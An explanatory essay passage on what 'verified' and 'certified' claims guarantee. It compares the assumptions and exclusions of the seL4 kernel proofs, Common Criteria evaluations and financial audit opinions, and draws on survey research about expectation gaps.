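People misread the word "generalized" in reports about the Riemann hypothesis because it did not specify which version the checkers had accepted. Certificates for software and company accounts cause similar confusion. To find out what such a statement guarantees, a reader can check its criteria, its assumptions, the version of the artifact it covers, the issuer's level of confidence, and what it leaves out.

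### The seL4 proofs

seL4, the verified operating-system kernel mentioned earlier, has unusually frank documentation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several properties. Functional correctness means that the C code does what the formal specification describes and nothing more. Binary correctness means that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The security proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from altering another's data (integrity), learning its secrets (confidentiality) or interfering with its resources (availability).

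The configuration determines which of these properties a user gets. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness, binary correctness, integrity and confidentiality for the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board. For 64-bit x86 processors, it lists only functional correctness, and even that excludes the "fast path", an optimised route for common operations. The list also goes out of date. In May 2026 it still described the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as unfinished, but *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* has since announced the last of them.

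The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the assumptions, including these:

- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (the figure for Arm).
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel and put it into a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages caches and address translation correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave.
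- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The Foundation says it knows the last assumption is false. For example, a program may learn something about its neighbour by timing its own memory accesses, and the model does not include time. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Sison's talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) still described the next steps towards a proof that covers timing.

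The Foundation argues that such assumptions are not limitations, because an exhaustive list reduces many thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces that people can examine. This is an advantage over an ordinary kernel, but attackers can also read the list. Rushby notes that people who test secure systems by trying to break into them target the assumptions behind a proof, since these are the most attractive points of attack.

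One of these assumptions failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, reports a critical fault in the 32-bit Arm kernel. A program with enough authority could crash the kernel by asking it to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had this fault, which this report classes as a model gap. It affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works.

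Four months earlier, Heiser (2026) had written in *seL4*, an article for reliability engineers, that verification rules out "kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". The article lists the assumptions on an earlier page and refers to them again in the paragraph just before this sentence, but anyone who quoted only the sentence about crashes would have been wrong.

The Foundation also reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code. The July crash does not change this record if one attributes it to the proofs' assumptions, as the release notes do. The record is impressive evidence about the proofs, but it does not measure how often verified configurations fail for any reason, which is what an owner whose machine has crashed needs to know.

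### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor or another author writes a *Security Target*, which states what the product is supposed to protect, against which threats, and how. According to the evaluation laboratory atsec (2024), the developer and evaluator use this document to agree on the product's exact security properties and the exact scope of the evaluation.

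The thing under evaluation may be only part of a product, such as a database without its client software. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) says that nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. The configuration matters too, because switching on an option can make a product violate its requirements. The instructions for the evaluated version may therefore allow just one configuration, while the ordinary manual allows many. (A new edition of the underlying standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026, so these details come from the previous edition.)

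The Security Target divides the protective measures into two groups. Evaluators check the measures in the product and assume that those in its surroundings, such as a locked server room or a trustworthy administrator, are in place. The argument has the same form as Zave and Jackson's turnstile example. If the product meets its requirements and the surroundings meet theirs, the measures counter the listed threats.

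A Common Criteria evaluation checks whether security measures are *correct*, meaning that they do what is claimed for them, and *sufficient*, meaning that they would counter the threats if they worked as claimed. The second check goes beyond ordinary verification because it examines the specification. But it covers only the listed threats, so measures can count as sufficient even if they don't protect against an attack nobody thought of.

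Certificates often give an *Evaluation Assurance Level* from 1 to 7. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a university lecture, explains that the level describes how carefully the developer worked and how rigorous the evaluation was. Buyers can easily mistake it for a grade of security. The lecture puts the cost of level 2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and of level 4 at $300,000 to $750,000, with the extra money paying for more scrutiny of the same claim.

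Suppose a messaging program passes at level 4 with a Security Target that covers only the recording of failed logins and assumes every user of the network is honest. A rival passes at level 2 with a Security Target that covers encrypting messages against hostile users of the same network. There is better evidence for the first program's claim, but a journalist protecting a source needs the encryption, and evaluating the first program at level 7 would not add it.

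The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* describes seL4 as "Beyond Common Criteria EAL7" in its development requirements. This is reasonable if it refers to the depth of the proof. But an evaluation may also include checks that no proof contains, such as inspecting the physical security of the developer's premises, so a proof and an evaluation cannot be ranked on a single scale.

### Audit opinions and suitable criteria

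A company's auditor also judges its accounts against a specification. International Standard on Auditing 700 (ISA 700), which governs the auditor's report, requires the opinion to name the financial reporting framework, such as International Financial Reporting Standards. The same company can report different profits under two frameworks, and each set of accounts can comply with its own framework.

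The standard distinguishes two types of framework. Under a *compliance framework*, the auditor says only that the accounts follow the rules. Under a *fair presentation framework*, the auditor says that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, or give a true and fair view of it. Managers may then need to disclose more than the rules require and, in extremely rare cases, to depart from a rule so that the accounts are not misleading. The specification itself therefore allows for the requirement gap. A proof checker could not apply such a clause, because somebody has to judge when following the rule would mislead.

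The phrase "in all material respects" excludes errors too small to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors offer *reasonable assurance*, which the standards describe as high but not absolute. They work partly from samples, and they can miss clever fraud. They may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it. But they also look beyond the books, for instance by attending stock counts and writing to banks. Clark and Wilson wanted outside checks of this kind.

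Under ISA 700, the auditor largely takes the framework as given. ISAE 3000, a related standard for other kinds of assurance, requires the practitioner to judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended readers must have access to them.

A hypothetical retailer wants a certificate that it delivers 95 percent of its orders on time. Of 1,000 orders, 700 arrived by the date originally promised. Another 250 arrived by a later date that the retailer had since entered in its system. The last 50 missed even the revised date. If "on time" means "by the latest date in the system", the 95 percent figure is correct.

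The criterion is reliable, since any two auditors would get the same number. It is not neutral, because the retailer can improve its score by moving dates. It isn't very relevant to customers, who care about the original promise, and most readers would misunderstand it. A practitioner who follows ISAE 3000 should refuse to use this criterion unless the retailer changes it, although a program that checks the calculation would accept it.

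ISAE 3000 makes a named person responsible for asking whether the specification is any good, which a theorem prover does not. The requirement gap remains, because practitioners can misjudge criteria, and the standard lets them presume that criteria from the law or a recognised standard-setter are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

The table compares the three kinds of statement.

| Question | seL4 proofs | Common Criteria certificate | Audit opinion |
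|---|---|---|---|
| Which criteria? | formal specification and security properties | Security Target | named reporting framework |
| Which assumptions? | hardware, assembly code, boot code and others | surroundings meet their own objectives | documents are genuine unless there is reason for doubt |
| Which version? | particular code and configuration | particular version and permitted configurations | accounts for a stated period |
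| How much confidence? | machine-checked proof | scrutiny at the stated level | high but not absolute |
| What is excluded? | timing leaks, application programs | everything outside the evaluated part | immaterial errors, the company's future success |

None of the three comes with a probability. Rushby's method could supply one for a proof, but only as an assessor's degree of belief.

### What the public expects from auditors

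Accounting researchers have studied for decades how the public understands audits. They call the difference between what people expect from auditors and what auditors deliver the *audit expectation gap*. Brenda Porter's 1993 paper *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, based on a survey in New Zealand, divided it into three parts:

| Part of the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Auditors did not do what the standards required | 16% |
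| The standards did not require something people could reasonably expect | 50% |
| People expected something unreasonable | 34% |

The first part resembles an evaluation gap and the second a requirement gap. Only the third is mainly the reader's mistake, so by these figures, teaching the public what an audit is would still leave about two-thirds of the gap.

The percentages are shares of Porter's measure of the gap, not of the people surveyed. They depend on which duties the questionnaire listed and which expectations count as reasonable. Porter treated an expectation as reasonable if the benefits of the duty would justify its cost, so a different estimate of the cost of detecting fraud could move that duty from the second part to the third, even if the survey answers stayed the same.

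The expectation gap has not gone away. *Closing the Expectation Gap in Audit*, published by the accountancy body ACCA in 2019, surveyed about 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. About 70 percent thought that audit should evolve to prevent company failures. Auditors do not promise to prevent failures, and a failing company can publish accurate accounts. But the question was about what audit *should* do, so people who know what an audit covers could also have agreed.

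*The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott, 2012) tested the effect of wording in an experiment with auditors, financial analysts and students. Some participants read the full auditor's report, which explains who is responsible for what, and others read only the opinion. The explanations did not narrow the expectation gap. Standard-setters have since revised the report, and a newer version might do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that a paragraph of caveats will correct readers' expectations.

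### What experts expect from formal methods

There seems to be much less evidence on how people understand "formally verified". The largest relevant survey here, *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), invited 170 specialists and received 130 replies. The invitation list began with 94 people connected with a conference on industrial uses of formal methods, grew to 230, and was cut to 170 using a scoring procedure meant to balance countries, industries and styles of work.

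They asked whether formal methods, used with rigorous tools, can deliver certain benefits. The percentages who answered "definitely" or "probably" were:

| Benefit | Definitely | Probably |
|---|---|---|
| Improved system safety | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| Better software quality | 81.5 | 16.9 |
| Enhanced cybersecurity | 65.4 | 31.5 |
| Easier certification | 61.5 | 35.4 |
| Cheaper software development | 19.2 | 40.8 |

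The experts were less certain about cybersecurity than about safety. In answers to a related question, some explained that nobody can foresee and formalise every attack, and gave side channels as an example. This matches the seL4 Foundation's list of assumptions.

Opinions differed more on whether people can design trustworthy systems *without* formal methods. About 38 percent thought this definitely or probably possible, and 62 percent probably or definitely impossible. In fifteen comments, respondents gave counterexamples such as aeroplanes, which people generally trust. In others, they asked what "trustworthy" meant. Garavel and colleagues found that respondents also understood "formal methods" in at least four ways, although the questionnaire had defined the term. Since specialists disagree about what these terms mean, a buyer can hardly be expected to know what a vendor means by them.

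The 40 missing replies matter far less than the choice of whom to invite. About 120 people answered "definitely" on safety, which would be 71 percent of those invited even if everyone who did not reply had disagreed. But the people invited have made careers in formal methods, so their agreement that the methods improve safety is weaker evidence than the same agreement among, say, accident investigators. The question also asked what formal methods *can* deliver, not what a particular proof guarantees.

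*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports an online survey of professionals in Europe and North America, which found an increased intention to use formal methods in industry. An engineer can intend to use a method without knowing exactly what its results cover. Neither survey asked people who buy verified software what they think "verified" guarantees, so the misunderstanding that worried Smith, though plausible, is largely unmeasured.

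A survey cannot show that a certificate is right. The fault in seL4's cache maintenance would have existed even if every respondent had believed that seL4 could not crash. Surveys also record what people say, which may differ from what they do. A manager who ticks "verified means free of bugs" on a questionnaire may still keep a backup. To find out whether wording affects decisions, researchers would have to give similar buyers differently worded certificates and observe what they do.

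### Rewriting "seL4 is verified"

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk on behalf of the seL4 project, Andronick gives four warnings. Someone who has downloaded seL4 may not have a verified kernel, because not every configuration is verified. A system built on a verified configuration may not isolate its programs, because the designer may have given them access to one another's memory. "Verified" does not mean "no bugs". And when other vendors say "verified", they may mean only that a tool found no division by zero.

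The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Trademark Guidelines* turn part of this advice into rules. A company may advertise that its product is "built on the formally verified seL4 microkernel" only if the product uses a verified configuration. This rule would prevent some overclaiming of the kind that led to the VIPER dispute, but the approved wording leaves out which properties are verified. Vendors using the x86 and Sabre Lite configurations could both use it, although only the Sabre Lite configuration has a proof that the kernel protects secrets.

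A fuller claim for the Sabre Lite, as of May 2026, might read:

> We built the seL4 kernel in the configuration `ARM_verified` for the Sabre Lite board, and it runs on one processor core. Machine-checked proofs show that its verified C code, and the machine code compiled from it, behave as seL4's formal specification describes. They also show that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission, if the system's access rights meet the conditions in the security theorems. The proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled; that the assembly code, the boot code and the management of caches and address translation are correct; that no device bypasses the kernel to overwrite memory; and that the proof tools and their logic are sound. They do not cover timing leaks, debugging interfaces, mistakes in application programs, or whether the specification describes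 what you need.

An x86 user can see from the stated configuration that the claim is about a different one, and a system designer can see from the condition on access rights that the kernel will enforce even a bad policy. If a carmaker gives the music player permission to write to the brake controller's memory, the kernel lets it do so.

The July crash would not have contradicted this claim, because the claim lists cache management as an assumption. An engineer who read it would have known that the proof did not cover that code and that somebody should test it, but not that the fault existed.

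The last exclusion is the requirement gap. The seL4 Foundation writes that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Heiser adds that proving particular properties of the specification, as the security proofs do, narrows this gap but does not close it.

### Does careful wording shift responsibility to the reader?

One could object that a claim like this protects its author more than its reader, because when something fails, the vendor can point to the assumption that was false. Cars with seL4 in them are on sale, and their buyers cannot inspect boot code or judge whether a network card might overwrite the kernel. For them, a list of assumptions may be little better than a notice that says "use at your own risk".

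The objection is partly right. The experiment with auditors' reports suggests that longer explanations may not help ordinary readers much. A vendor can also choose a weak specification, describe it accurately and leave buyers to discover that it omits what they care about, as in the example of the program that only records failed logins.

The short claim, "seL4 is verified", depends on the same boot code and hardware as the longer claim, which lists them, so a buyer who relies on the short one bears the same risk without knowing it. The longer claim at least lets someone with the right expertise look for the weak points and tell others.

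The longer claim lacks a name next to each assumption to show who is responsible for it. For a car, the processor's manufacturer could take responsibility for the hardware, the kernel's developers for the assembly and boot code, and the carmaker for the devices and access rights. If nobody will take responsibility for timing leaks, the carmaker should either keep secrets off that processor or tell customers about the risk. Common Criteria goes some way towards this by requiring clear instructions about a product's surroundings, as does ISAE 3000 by requiring the practitioner to judge the criteria.

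Someone must also be responsible for the whole system. The abstract of Anjana Rajan's keynote, in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), warns that each component may behave exactly as proven "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable". The carmaker is responsible for the car because it chose the parts and can test them together. Its engineers need the long version of the claim, while the driver needs a statement about the car from a company that has read the long version and accepts liability if its own part of it turns out to be false.
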